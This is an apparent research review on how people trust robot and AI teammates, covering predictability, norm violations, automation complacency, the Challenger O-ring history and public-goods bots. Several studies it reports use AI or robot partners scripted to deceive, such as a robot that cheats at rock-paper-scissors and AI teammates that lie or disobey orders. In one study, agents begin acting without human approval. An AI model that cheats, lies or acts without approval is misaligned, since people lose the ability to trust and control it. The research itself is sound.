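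The team's score correlated only weakly with the ratings (0.20, leaving out an agent that moved at random). Agents that used a greater variety of moves got better ratings, with a correlation of 0.30. This measure of variety is the entropy of an agent's moves over whole games, so an agent can have a high value and still do the same thing whenever the situation is the same. The correlation therefore doesn't show that people enjoy unpredictability. The random agent had the highest entropy and the lowest ratings. Siu and colleagues expect people to want a repetitive partner in other work, such as manufacturing.

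Players could press a button whenever the agent made a move that seemed questionable. Of the card plays they flagged, 43% were certain to fail given the information the agent had. People can also mistake a good move for a blunder. Siu and colleagues mention AlphaGo's 37th move in a Go match against Lee Sedol, which looked like an error but turned out to be pivotal. In a cooperative game, a partner who makes such a move may lose the other player's trust before the move pays off.

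Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, compared agents with a human partner. Ninety-four students played two games each with another person, with a rule-based agent derived from human play, and with an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated how cooperative each partner was:

| | Human | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
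|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperativity overall** | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| **Item closest to predictability** | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The rule-based agent scored as well as a person on the predictability item. The small gap between them in overall cooperativity may partly reflect prejudice, since the researchers told players whether their partner was human just before the ratings. Prejudice can't explain the large gap between the two agents, but poor play might. As Attig and colleagues note, agents that train with a single partner tend to make more mistakes with anyone else, and players would probably mark down a clumsy partner even if they could anticipate it.

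An agent can also reduce the mismatch by learning to anticipate the person. Kantack fitted an agent to 376 of his own recorded decisions in Hanabi, and it chose the same move as he did 64% of the time. He then trained a second agent to play well with this imitation. The second agent averaged 16.5 points with 21 people it had never played with before, about four more than an Off-Belief agent in the same contest. It departed from human play by discarding more often, so that its partner had to discard less, and by being more careful about cards its partner singled out, because people sometimes single out cards that aren't playable.

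### Mistakes that people can learn to expect

People who can accept or override an AI system's advice need to predict when it will be wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. The boundary is parsimonious if it is simple to describe, and stochastic if the system errs in only some of the cases that look alike to the user.

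Suppose two systems each get 90 of 100 cases right. The first is wrong in all ten cases that involve a child, while the second's ten errors are scattered at random. A doctor who knows the first system's weakness can handle those ten cases without it and end up with no errors. With the second system, a doctor who checked ten cases at random would catch one error on average, and would have to check all 100 to be sure of catching all ten. So only the first system saves the doctor much work.

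In experiments, Bansal and colleagues found that people's mental models and the team's performance depended on both properties of the boundary and on the number of features people had to consider in each case. The evidence is still limited, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of error.

What a person has learned about when a system errs can also go out of date when the system is updated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) shows that an update can make a system more accurate but the team worse. If the doctor's system now handles children correctly but makes five errors among adults, its accuracy has risen from 90% to 95%. But a doctor who hasn't noticed the change still takes over the children's cases and accepts all the advice about adults, so the team goes from no errors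 to five.

### Effort and safety

A person who seems to be working less may be relying on the partner or ignoring it. Liu and colleagues' participants used the joystick less, probably because they could see that the arm was going to the right object and let it continue. In Siu and colleagues' first Hanabi study, players disagreed about which agent required more mental effort. Some found the Other-Play agent undemanding because they had given up on it. After it failed to act on several hints, one player said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." A low workload rating is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the person was still trying to do.

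People can also feel safer than they are. In the tea experiment, they rated functional motion lower for safety and comfort than predictable or legible motion. Some leaned away from the arm or reached around it, but most were willing to work while it moved, and they complained mainly that it was hard to coordinate with. Dragan and colleagues suspect that being in a laboratory made people trust the robot too much. Legible motion showed the robot's goal sooner than predictable motion, but people rated the two equally safe.

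In the familiarization study, people became more comfortable near the robot as they learned to predict it. Many then trusted it too much and moved closer than they should have. Comfort can also come from cues that designers add. *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lee, 2017) describes a study of factory workers who felt safe close to a robot because its eyes seemed to show where it would move next. The cue was accurate because the eyes were programmed to follow the arm, but workers also came to believe from it that the robot had some understanding of what it was doing. A worker who believes that might expect the robot to stop for a hand in its way.

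None of these experiments recorded how often people got hurt. Accident investigations, such as the one into Asiana Flight 214, are better evidence of that kind of harm, but they don't show how often the same surprise happened without causing an accident.

### A partner that people understand and still reject

People can also dislike a partner they have no particular trouble understanding. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), 287 people played an online game in which a person and an agent caught moving targets for a shared score. Each target was worth up to 15 points and disappeared once either player caught it. The five agents used the same planning method but differed slightly in how they treated their partner. Participants played with two agents and chose the one they preferred, then repeated this with a different number of targets on the screen.

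| Agent | How it treats the person | Chosen with up to 5 targets | Chosen with up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignorant** | Ignores which target the person is pursuing | 20% | 23% |
| **Omit** | Leaves alone any target the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| **Divide** | Also stays in the half of the area away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| **Delay** | Like Omit, but pauses before choosing its next target | 50% | 54% |
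| **Bottom-Feeder** | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

With few targets, teams with the Ignorant agent scored highest, closely followed by teams with Omit. With many targets, Omit's teams were slightly ahead, though this may have been chance. Team scores alone would have given a designer little reason to reject the Ignorant agent, but people preferred almost any other partner.

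They did not find it harder to understand, and gave all five agents similar ratings when asked whether they had understood the agent's intentions. With many targets, understanding helped predict people's choices, as did whether the agent was easy and fun to play with. When the researchers tried to predict choices from events in the game, neither the person's score nor the agent's made a noticeable difference, but people preferred agents whose scores were close to their own. They minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. With few targets, they also avoided agents that often took a target they were already chasing. One participant complained that such an agent "felt like it was competing against me."

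## How do people react to a partner that breaks norms?

Players understood the Ignorant agent but rejected it because they disliked how it treated them. To study such reactions directly, researchers script a robot or AI teammate to do something improper and compare it with one that behaves well. The improper act usually surprises people too, so it is hard to tell whether they are reacting to the impropriety or the surprise.

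### A robot that cheats

Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, had 80 people each play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a humanoid robot, which a hidden operator controlled. The first ten rounds were normal. In the next ten, the robot did something unusual the first two times it lost. What it did depended on the group, each of which had 20 people:

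- **Cheating:** it changed its hand gesture to a winning one and announced that it had won.
- **Cursing:** it swore and conceded the round.
- **Insulting:** it conceded, but told the player, "you still suck at this game."
- **Control:** it said it needed to stretch its hand, then opened and closed it.

Cursing, insults and cheating each provoked visible emotion in far more people than the stretch did. Cursing and insults tended to amuse people, while cheating more often caused anger, confusion or surprise. Players in the cheating group spoke 35% of all their words in the two unusual rounds out of 30, compared with 15% for insults, 10% for cursing and 6.5% for the stretch. Talking equally in every round would give 6.7%, so the stretch evidently didn't make people talk more. Players also rated the cheating robot less fair and less honest than the others.

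The robot announced the stretch, which served as the control, but cheated without warning. The two actions therefore differed in warning as well as in whether the robot broke a norm. Reactions to the curse and the insult were somewhat weaker the second time, and Yasuda and colleagues suggest that an exact repetition is no longer novel. The second cheat could look different from the first because it depended on the player's gesture. Cheating was also the only violation that took a win away from the player. By round 20, a player might have expected the robot to cheat whenever it lost, but it never cheated again, so the experiment could not show whether people mind cheating less once they expect it.

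Yasuda and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Litoiu and colleagues in which a robot cheated at a game by changing its gesture to win, lose or tie. People were most likely to see the robot as an agent with intentions of its own when it cheated to win. The robot's gain at the player's expense seems to have mattered, because neither surprise nor rule-breaking alone explains the result. Cheating to lose is presumably at least as surprising as cheating to win, and changing the gesture breaks the rules whoever benefits.

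### Errors in conversation

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) found that people become suspicious of humanoid robots that make conversational mistakes, especially expressive robots. They reported this in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, a paper in *Science Robotics*. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) ran an article by researchers from the study.

In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men talked with a robot called Pepper and made decisions with its advice. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half of them, and stayed still with the rest. It made no errors in the first two interactions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its advice with illogical reasons. Trust in both versions fell sharply, and the robot's influence on the men's decisions fell by more than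 half.

With the expressive robot, the errors also increased activity in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds. Levels of the hormone oxytocin rose, and higher levels were associated with lower trust. But people trusted both robots less after the errors and were less influenced by them, so the evidence that expressiveness makes errors more damaging comes mainly from links between these measures, some of them found in exploratory analyses.

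Topoglu and colleagues call the errors "cooperative norm violations," but the errors were surprising as well as rude, because two faultless conversations had taught participants to expect sensible remarks. In the researchers' account, which IMPO reprinted as *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, people "seemed caught off guard", and one of the brain regions responds when either expectations or norms are broken. The paper reports small, consistent support from further analyses in which the order was balanced. Even so, people may have followed the advice less often simply because it was bad.

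### Theft, crowding and bad manners

In *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (Lawrence, 2023), a robot competed with people in a scavenger hunt. With one group, it stole the participant's object, damaged boxes labelled "fragile", made a disruptive noise in a shared laboratory and used up part of the participant's turn. This group trusted the robot less, enjoyed the game less and felt more discomfort than a group whose robot behaved well.

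Lawrence classes the theft and damage as breaches of injunctive norms (what people approve of) and the other two acts as breaches of descriptive norms (what people usually do). The distinction resembles Bicchieri's between normative and empirical expectations. The same group experienced both kinds of breach, so we can't tell from its overall loss of trust how much each contributed. The four acts were also so different that someone who had just seen the robot steal an object would have had little reason to expect the noise.

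*Making Appearances* (Joosse, Lohse and colleagues, 2021) found that people were more lenient towards robots that invaded their personal space than towards people who did. They may apply a looser norm to robots, or they may expect robots to be clumsy. In a second study, the researchers varied a robot's sound, size and speed, and found that the robot could soften people's reactions by communicating its intent. A signal makes the approach easier to foresee but no less intrusive, which suggests that surprise was part of the problem. However, people may also have reacted better because a robot that signals seems more considerate.

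Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues compared AI teammates that followed traditional etiquette for machines with AI teammates that ignored it. People trusted the polite teammates more and thought the AI and the team performed better, though not every polite behaviour appealed to everyone. A teammate that follows familiar etiquette is probably also easier to anticipate, so predictability may explain part of the difference.

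Reactions can change as people gain experience. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, two people worked through three missions with an AI teammate that acted either ethically or unethically and was secretly played by a person. Unethical actions affected nearly every measure of trust, including how closely people monitored the AI and how much they feared it. By the third mission, trust in the AI had recovered to its level after the first.

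This recovery could mean that people had stopped being surprised, forgiven the AI, or grown used to working with it. It doesn't necessarily mean that trust was fully restored. The researchers measured trust after each mission, so the first score may already have reflected a loss.

### Explanations, promises and repair

In *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024) asked 156 people online to respond to scenarios about human and AI teammates. Trust in the AI rose when it explained why it had disobeyed an order, but fell when it explained why it had lied. This suggests that people don't lose trust only because an AI's behaviour puzzles them, since a clear explanation should then have helped in both cases.

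An explanation can make an AI's disobedience or lie easier to understand. It may also justify disobedience, for example by showing that the order would have caused harm. Explaining a lie confirms that the AI deceived someone deliberately, and people may not believe the explanation. The result suggests that the damage from a lie comes largely from the breach itself, and that understanding the lie better does not repair the damage.

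Other attempts at repair have had limited success. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot responded to its errors in construction-style tasks with facial and vocal expressions. People felt better about the interaction but only partly regained their belief in the robot's reliability and abilities.

In Kroon's (2025) *Put Words into Action*, 30 people each led a search-and-rescue mission with two artificial agents, which began to act without approval about a third of the way through. An agent then promised to do better, and for one of two groups it also reduced its own autonomy and let the person restrict its cooperation with the second agent. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but a study this small could easily have missed a moderate difference.

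A promise can also make the next violation worse. If it persuades a cart driver that a robot will now rarely fail to yield, another failure will surprise the driver more, and the robot will also have broken its promise. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) studied a broken promise in a game with 82 people and compared apologies with denials. Promises make it especially difficult to separate surprise from norm violation, because a promise creates both an expectation and an obligation.

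### Why one violation isn't enough

Suppose that a person's loss of trust depends on both the violation and the surprise:

loss of trust = a × violation + b × surprisal + c × violation × surprisal

Violation is 1 if the act breaks a norm and 0 if it doesn't. Here a is the penalty for the violation itself, b is the penalty per bit of surprise, and c is the extra penalty per bit when the act breaks a norm.

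If a driver thinks a robot is 95% likely to yield, the surprise is 4.32 bits when it doesn't yield and 0.07 bits when it does. The difference in lost trust between the two cases is therefore a + 4.25b + 4.32c. An experiment that compares one violation with good behaviour measures only this total, which many combinations of a, b and c would produce. More participants would make the estimate of the total more precise but would not separate a, b and c.

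Some researchers define norm violation in a way that overlaps with unpredictability. *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* defines it as a departure from the usual script for an encounter, or the use of a wrong social signal, and gives "unexpected actions" as an example. *Trouble and Repair in Child–Robot Interaction* describes a classroom robot's active norm violations as "unexpected and undesirable." Researchers can also use the same experiment as evidence about either property. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* cites work by Short and colleagues as a sign that unpredictable behaviour engages people. Yasuda and colleagues describe what is apparently the same study as an experiment on cheating.

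*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports an experiment with 14 usable participants. A robot's violation significantly reduced their moral trust in it but not their performance trust, which is trust that the robot is capable and reliable.

This suggests that the violation mainly damaged people's belief that the robot was ethical. However, the change in performance trust was close to statistical significance (p = 0.07), so a larger sample might have shown that the violation affected performance trust too.

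### A robot that takes the lift first

None of the studies described here fully varies norm violation and predictability independently. The closest is *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024). In this online experiment, 335 people watched videos in which they and a delivery robot both needed a small lift. Each trial had several steps:

1. A text said either that the robot would give people priority or that it would not always do so.
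2. Participants estimated the probability that it would go first. They did this again after watching it arrive.
3. They chose whether to let it go first.
4. The robot went first or waited, regardless of their choice. If it went first, they had to wait 30 seconds.
5. They rated how acceptable the robot was, among other things.

Each participant completed one trial in which the robot said nothing and another in which it asked to go first, either politely ("Would you please let me go first?") or as a command ("Let me go first!").

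The text changed people's forecasts as intended. In the second trial, those told that the robot would be assertive gave it an average 75% chance of going first, compared with 30% for the others. At those probabilities, seeing it go first carries 0.42 and 1.74 bits of surprise. The main study covered three of the four combinations, and a pre-study with 72 people covered the other:

| | Robot waits | Robot goes first |
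|---|---|---|
| **Text says it will wait** | Expected and polite | Surprising and pushy |
| **Text says it will be assertive** | Surprising but polite (pre-study only) | Expected but pushy |

When the text said that the robot would wait and the robot made no request, people accepted it less if it went first than if it waited. But going first was both more surprising and less polite, so this comparison can't separate the effect of surprise from that of impoliteness. In the pre-study, people accepted a robot that waited unexpectedly about as much as one that waited as expected. This suggests that surprise does little harm when the act is considerate, though such a small study could have missed a moderate effect.

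The paper reports no clear test of how acceptance of the robot going first differed between people who expected it and people who did not, which would be the most useful comparison. When people expected the robot to be assertive and it asked politely, 83% were willing to let it go first. The figure was 62% in the group that was told the robot would wait and then saw it go first after a polite request. However, people made this choice before they saw what the robot did in that trial, so it wasn't a reaction to the robot going first.

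Besides changing what people expected the robot to do, the text may have changed what they thought it was allowed to do. It explained that the robot would not always give way "in order to deliver the food efficiently", and some people may have taken this as permission for the robot to go first.

Another result suggests that surprise was not the only thing people minded. Some people had read that the robot would wait, but it went ahead. Those who had wanted to go first accepted the robot much less than those who had agreed to let it go first, perhaps because the robot had overruled only the first group's wishes. The people who refused to give way may also have disliked robots already.

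People were less willing to give way to the robot than they said they would be to a human courier. In the group that expected the robot to wait, heard a polite request and then saw it wait, 68% would let the robot go first, but 86% would let a person. So the leniency that Joosse and colleagues found when robots came too close doesn't seem to extend to every norm.

### Unpredictable wrongdoing by people

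Research on human supervisors suggests that unpredictability can make bad treatment more stressful. In *Is Consistently Unfair Better Than Sporadically Fair* (Matta, Scott and colleagues, 2017), 202 students estimated a company's share price 180 times while wearing heart-rate monitors. Some students always received fair feedback from a supervisor, some always received unfair feedback, and some received a mixture. The mixture caused more physiological stress than consistently unfair feedback.

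*Good, bad or inconsistent*, from the University of Georgia, describes a survey of employees and supervisors at 95 companies over 15 days. Employees whose supervisors' behaviour varied most reported the most stress.

Unpredictability can therefore affect stress more than the number of violations does. But no group in the laboratory received treatment that was always fair yet hard to predict, so the experiment can't show how stressful unpredictability is without unfairness. Stress is also different from trust or blame. An employee could stay calm around a consistently unfair manager and still think the manager's behaviour is wrong.

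Unpredictability can also affect moral judgements. *Better the two devils you know, than the one you don't* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) found in six studies with 2,646 people that people prefer more predictable wrongdoers. In an example from an earlier poster, *Better the Devil you Know Than the Devil you Don’t* (Walker, 2019), Gerald breaks a stranger's jaw for no reason, while Richard breaks a man's jaw to escape from a bank he has just robbed. Richard has committed an extra crime, but people can understand why he threw the punch. Participants tended to judge people like Gerald as less predictable and less moral.

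Marginal Revolution's *People want predictability in their moral partners* (2021) describes related experiments on people who sacrifice one person to save five. Participants considered people who made the sacrifice less moral than people who refused to act, but this preference disappeared when the researchers made those who sacrificed someone seem more predictable. If people judge robots the same way, surprise may change how wrong a violation seems, and c in the formula would not be zero.

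These studies rely on ratings of predictability, which can be ambiguous. Martin Turpin, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that people seem to use "predictable" as a broad term that can include being consistent, reliable or easy to understand. Asking participants to forecast behavior would measure the narrower property of whether they can predict it.

### An experiment that could separate the two

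The warehouse would suit an experiment that varies both factors. Participants would drive carts in a simulator, perhaps the open-source one that Kim, Cha and Jo plan to use to study apologies (*Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, 2026). Each participant would meet one robot that delays them at a random 20% of crossings.

Half of the participants would get a robot that causes the delay by failing to yield. The other half would get one that always yields but then blocks their route for just as long by leaving through a permitted lane. The delays need to be equal because people may otherwise react to how much time they lose. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) proposes a similar control, in which the robot's choice loses its team 100 points in both conditions, but the robot adds those points to its own score in only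 one.

A light on the cart would control whether drivers could predict the delays. For half of the drivers with each robot, it would come on just before the crossings where the robot was going to delay them. For the others, it would come on equally often but at random. The robots would behave the same way in both groups, so the number of violations would not change. The light should be on the cart rather than the robot because a robot that gave its own warning might seem more polite.

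The experiment would have four stages:

1. **Instruction.** Drivers learn the rule about yielding and that robots may leave by any lane. They then say whether a robot ought to yield.
2. **Learning.** They complete 50 crossings, including ten with delays, and can discover whether the light is useful.
3. **Test.** Before each of 50 more crossings, they state the probability that the robot will delay them. The simulator then records the robot's action and their braking.
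4. **Ratings.** They rate moral trust and performance trust, decide whether to give the robot another job, and say again whether a robot ought to yield.

The drivers' forecasts would show whether the light had helped them predict delays. Drivers who had learned to use it might give a coming delay a 95% chance, which is a surprisal of 0.07 bits. Drivers with the random light should end up giving it about a 20% chance, or 2.32 bits.

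Suppose that trust then fell by these invented amounts on a seven-point scale:

| | Useful light | Random light |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot blocks the route but breaks no rule** | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Robot fails to yield** | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Breaking the rule lowers the score by 1.0 point when there is almost no surprise, and surprise without a violation lowers it by 0.4. If the effects added up, the surprising violation would lower the score by 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.6 points. The actual drop is 2.4 points, so the remaining 0.8 comes from combining surprise with a violation.

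Asking drivers for forecasts might make them more careful, so some drivers should do the test without being asked. Comparing drivers' two answers about whether robots ought to yield would show whether they had come to accept the violations as normal. The experiment would also need to be large because, with equal groups, estimating the extra effect of the combination as precisely as the average effect of breaking the rule takes about four times as many people.

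## Can a predictable norm breaker be the greater danger?

People seem to prefer wrongdoers they can predict, and sporadic unfairness stressed students more than constant unfairness did. So a robot that always misbehaves might seem less of a problem than one that misbehaves occasionally. For example, a cart driver who knows that Robot B never yields can brake in time.

But braking protects only that driver at that crossing. Predictable misconduct might still do more harm in the long run if people stop watching for it, come to accept it, copy it, or conclude that nobody enforces the rules.

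### Watching a machine that fails at a steady rate

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether steady automation makes people less watchful. Forty people took part in two experiments with a simple flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 people.

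Each person manually kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. Meanwhile, the automation monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge drifted off centre. Usually the automation lit a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

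For one group, the automation caught faults at a constant rate, 14 of every 16 for half the group and 9 of every 16 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were much worse than people with variable automation at catching the faults the automation missed. In the 1992 data, the variable group caught over 80% of these faults after the first 40 minutes, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The two groups did about equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the variable group did not catch more faults by neglecting those tasks.

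Seeing more failures doesn't explain the difference either. Over the 100 minutes of automation, each person in the variable group had 45 faults left to catch. People with the less reliable constant automation had 70, yet they did not do significantly better than people with the more reliable constant automation, who had only 20. These subgroups were small, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

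Parasuraman and colleagues based their prediction on work by psychologist Ellen Langer. A person may form a fixed idea of a device on first using it, and every similar encounter then reinforces that idea. A fixed idea is harder to form when the device's performance keeps changing. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. People who had worked with constant automation became more watchful but never caught up with those whose automation had varied.

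A slightly erratic machine is not necessarily safer than a steady one. When people had only the gauges to watch in a study by Parasuraman and colleagues, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the machine's reliability varied. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Giving a busy supervisor less to do might therefore help them catch failures as much as making the machine less steady would.

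Individual failures in the experiment were also unpredictable. People knew at most how often the automation failed, not when it would fail. The researchers had told them only that it was not completely reliable, and the faults came at irregular intervals. Even for someone who had worked out that the automation missed two faults in 16, each miss would have carried 3 bits of surprise.

People with constant automation were therefore much like a driver who works beside Robot D, which fails at a steady 10% of crossings without warning. The result shows that a steady *rate* of failure can make people less watchful, but it doesn't show that they overlook failures they can predict. If the automation had always missed faults on the same gauge, people could have watched that gauge and ignored the other three.

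Drivers who regularly work around Robot B hardly have to watch for anything, because they brake at every crossing. People who haven't learned to brake there, such as visitors and new employees, are in more danger. Someone needs to warn them, but experienced drivers may no longer think the robot's behaviour is worth mentioning.

### Burnt seals that became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organisation comes to treat departures from its own standards as ordinary. She developed the idea in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

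The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the second flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one ring to a depth of 0.053 inches.

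Two more rings eroded on the tenth flight, in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that erosion could never exceed 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion would still seal. Based on that 0.005-inch margin, NASA approved the next launch and accepted that some erosion might occur, although the design had ruled it out.

It also became common. The commission's flight-by-flight table lists signs of hot gas at the rings on two of the first nine flights and 12 of the next 15. One of the first nine could not be checked because its boosters were lost at sea. Part of the increase probably came from a safety check. Engineers had raised the air pressure they used to test the seals for leaks, and the air seems to have blown holes in the protective putty that could let jets of gas reach the rings.

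In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan says the archives showed that NASA consistently followed a clear procedure for deciding whether to fly. She had expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. Engineers examined the damage after each flight and tried to fix the cause, and because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

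NASA's standard for acceptable erosion changed with experience. A member of the commission suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, that NASA had waived the limit and kept flying when erosion exceeded the expected maximum. Mulloy agreed that this had happened in a case where the first of a pair of rings had failed to seal.

In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to stop tracking the erosion as an open problem, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why he had requested this, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's system listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's last launch. Mulloy called that entry an error, but because of it, the final flight review did not treat the erosion as an open problem.

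This is strong evidence that people can become used to a dangerous fault. It is weaker evidence that *predictable* faults are the dangerous kind, because the erosion was never really predictable. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, made this objection in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. He pointed out that the damage varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint for reasons nobody understood. Officials relied on a formula fitted to earlier measurements, some of which were twice the value the formula gave and others half.

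The joints were at 31°F for Challenger's last launch, while the coldest earlier shuttle launch had been at 53°F. NASA had become used to a range of past results and expected the next launch to fall within it. Its managers were like a pilot before an automation surprise, who feels sure of what the machine will do because it has always done the same thing before.

Repetition didn't reassure everyone. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers that a failure in one of these joints could kill the crew. In October, his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on delays to the repair work with the word "HELP!" Vaughan observes, in a chapter on the Challenger and Columbia disasters, that a long run of warning signs gives people more chances to intervene. If the rings had looked perfect on 24 flights and then failed on the 25th, nobody would have had those chances.

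The commission instead found that the people who decided to launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings and would probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts. People cannot come to accept damage they have never heard about, but the two explanations can both be true if engineers and middle managers accepted the damage and therefore saw less reason to report it. After gas leaked past rings in October 1985, for example, nobody mentioned it at the highest-level review before the next flight.

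NASA lost Columbia in 2003 after a piece of foam from the fuel tank struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) applied Vaughan's concept again. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on 10% of the flights for which the board had visible evidence.

O-rings and foam are not agents, and they departed from engineers' expectations rather than from a social norm, but the warehouse's managers could make a similar mistake. After a year without a collision, a manager may conclude that Robot B is safe, when the drivers have been preventing collisions by braking. The manager might then buy ten more robots with the same software or let them run faster. Robot D's occasional near misses would probably lead to more complaints, making this mistake less likely.

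Drivers' acceptance can also change the norm without reducing the hazard. Even if everyone in the building agreed that robots go first, a visitor who stepped in front of Robot B would be in as much danger as before.

### A player that never contributes

Misconduct could also spread by example. Economists often study this with a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot. Everyone benefits from a full pot, but each player does best by free-riding, which means contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in. In many earlier experiments, people contributed more when others did and cut back when others didn't. A player who free-rides in every round might therefore gradually lead the rest of the group to contribute less.

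*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested this with 236 people in groups of three, with a bot as the fourth player in each group. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The software multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so each contributed token returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the player who gave it.

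The bot followed one of three fixed strategies. It contributed all its tokens every round, matched the group's average from the previous round, or contributed nothing. The researchers told some groups that the bot was an AI and others that it was a person, and did not tell any group its strategy.

Participants did regard free-riding as wrong. When asked afterwards how socially acceptable different contributions were, they gave a contribution of zero an average of 1.3, close to the bottom of the scale, and a full contribution 3.45. The researchers had predicted that the free-riding bot would erode cooperation, but they found no sign of it:

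| Bot's strategy | Change in people's contributions, compared with a bot that gave everything | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Matched the group's average** | 2.8 tokens lower | 8.2 lower to 2.6 higher |
| **Gave nothing** | 1.1 tokens higher | 4.5 lower to 6.7 higher |

Neither difference was statistically significant. In every condition, people began by contributing roughly 40 to 50 tokens and ended at about 30 to 40, the usual decline in such games. They then decided once whether to cooperate with one member of their group, and the bot's earlier strategy did not systematically affect that decision either. Whether people believed the bot was an AI or a person made little difference.

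The statistical model behind the table's figures also adjusts for what others contributed in the previous round. If that amount includes the bot's contribution, the adjustment excludes from the estimates the main way a free-rider would discourage people. The unadjusted averages don't have this problem and largely overlapped too.

A more serious limitation is that players saw only the group's total. They could not tell whether one player had given nothing or several had given a little less, so the two other people's choices partly hid the bot's. Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have weakened the bot's influence. The bot was perfectly regular, but the players had no way to learn its pattern. A cart driver can see which robot fails to yield, so misconduct in the warehouse might spread more easily than it did in the experiment. It might also spread less, because drivers could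 blame Robot B alone and continue to yield to one another.

None of the three bots was erratic, so the experiment can't show whether predictable free-riding is more contagious than unpredictable free-riding. A better test would let players see every contribution and compare a bot that gives 50 tokens every time with one that randomly gives either nothing or everything. Both should give the same amount on average, so that only the regularity differs. A bot that always gives nothing could then show the effect of the violation itself.

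A norm violation can do harm without other people copying it. Even if nobody changed their own behaviour, each person received 37.5 fewer tokens per round with the free-riding bot than with the bot that always gave everything.

### What people learn from a pointless rule

An agent may do damage by predictably ignoring a rule that seems to protect nobody, such as a rule about what colour to wear at a funeral. According to research on "silly rules", people can learn from a pointless rule whether their group enforces the important ones.

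*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studies how silly rules affect agents that learn by trial and error. It also describes an earlier computer simulation in which events shook members' confidence that their group could enforce its important rules. Groups that also had silly rules were better at keeping their members, provided that these rules placed little burden on them. The silly rules gave members more chances to see whether enforcement was still working, so they could better judge whether to stay.

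In the 2020 study, eight agents at a time gathered berries on a grid. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one of the 24 types was poisonous. About 100 steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. The delay made it very hard for agents to learn which berry had caused the loss.

A rule against eating that berry could help. An agent that broke the rule changed colour in the eyes of the others, who could punish it with a beam:

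- Firing the beam cost the punisher 20 points and the target 35.
- If the target had broken a rule, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.
- If the target was innocent, the punisher received nothing, and the group lost 55 points in total.

Some populations had no rule, some had only the rule against the poisonous berry, and some also had a rule against a harmless one. The populations without a rule never learned to avoid the poison, and those with both rules avoided it better than those with one. Late in training, the populations with both rules also ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although twice as many types were forbidden. Some populations with one rule relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but none with both rules did.

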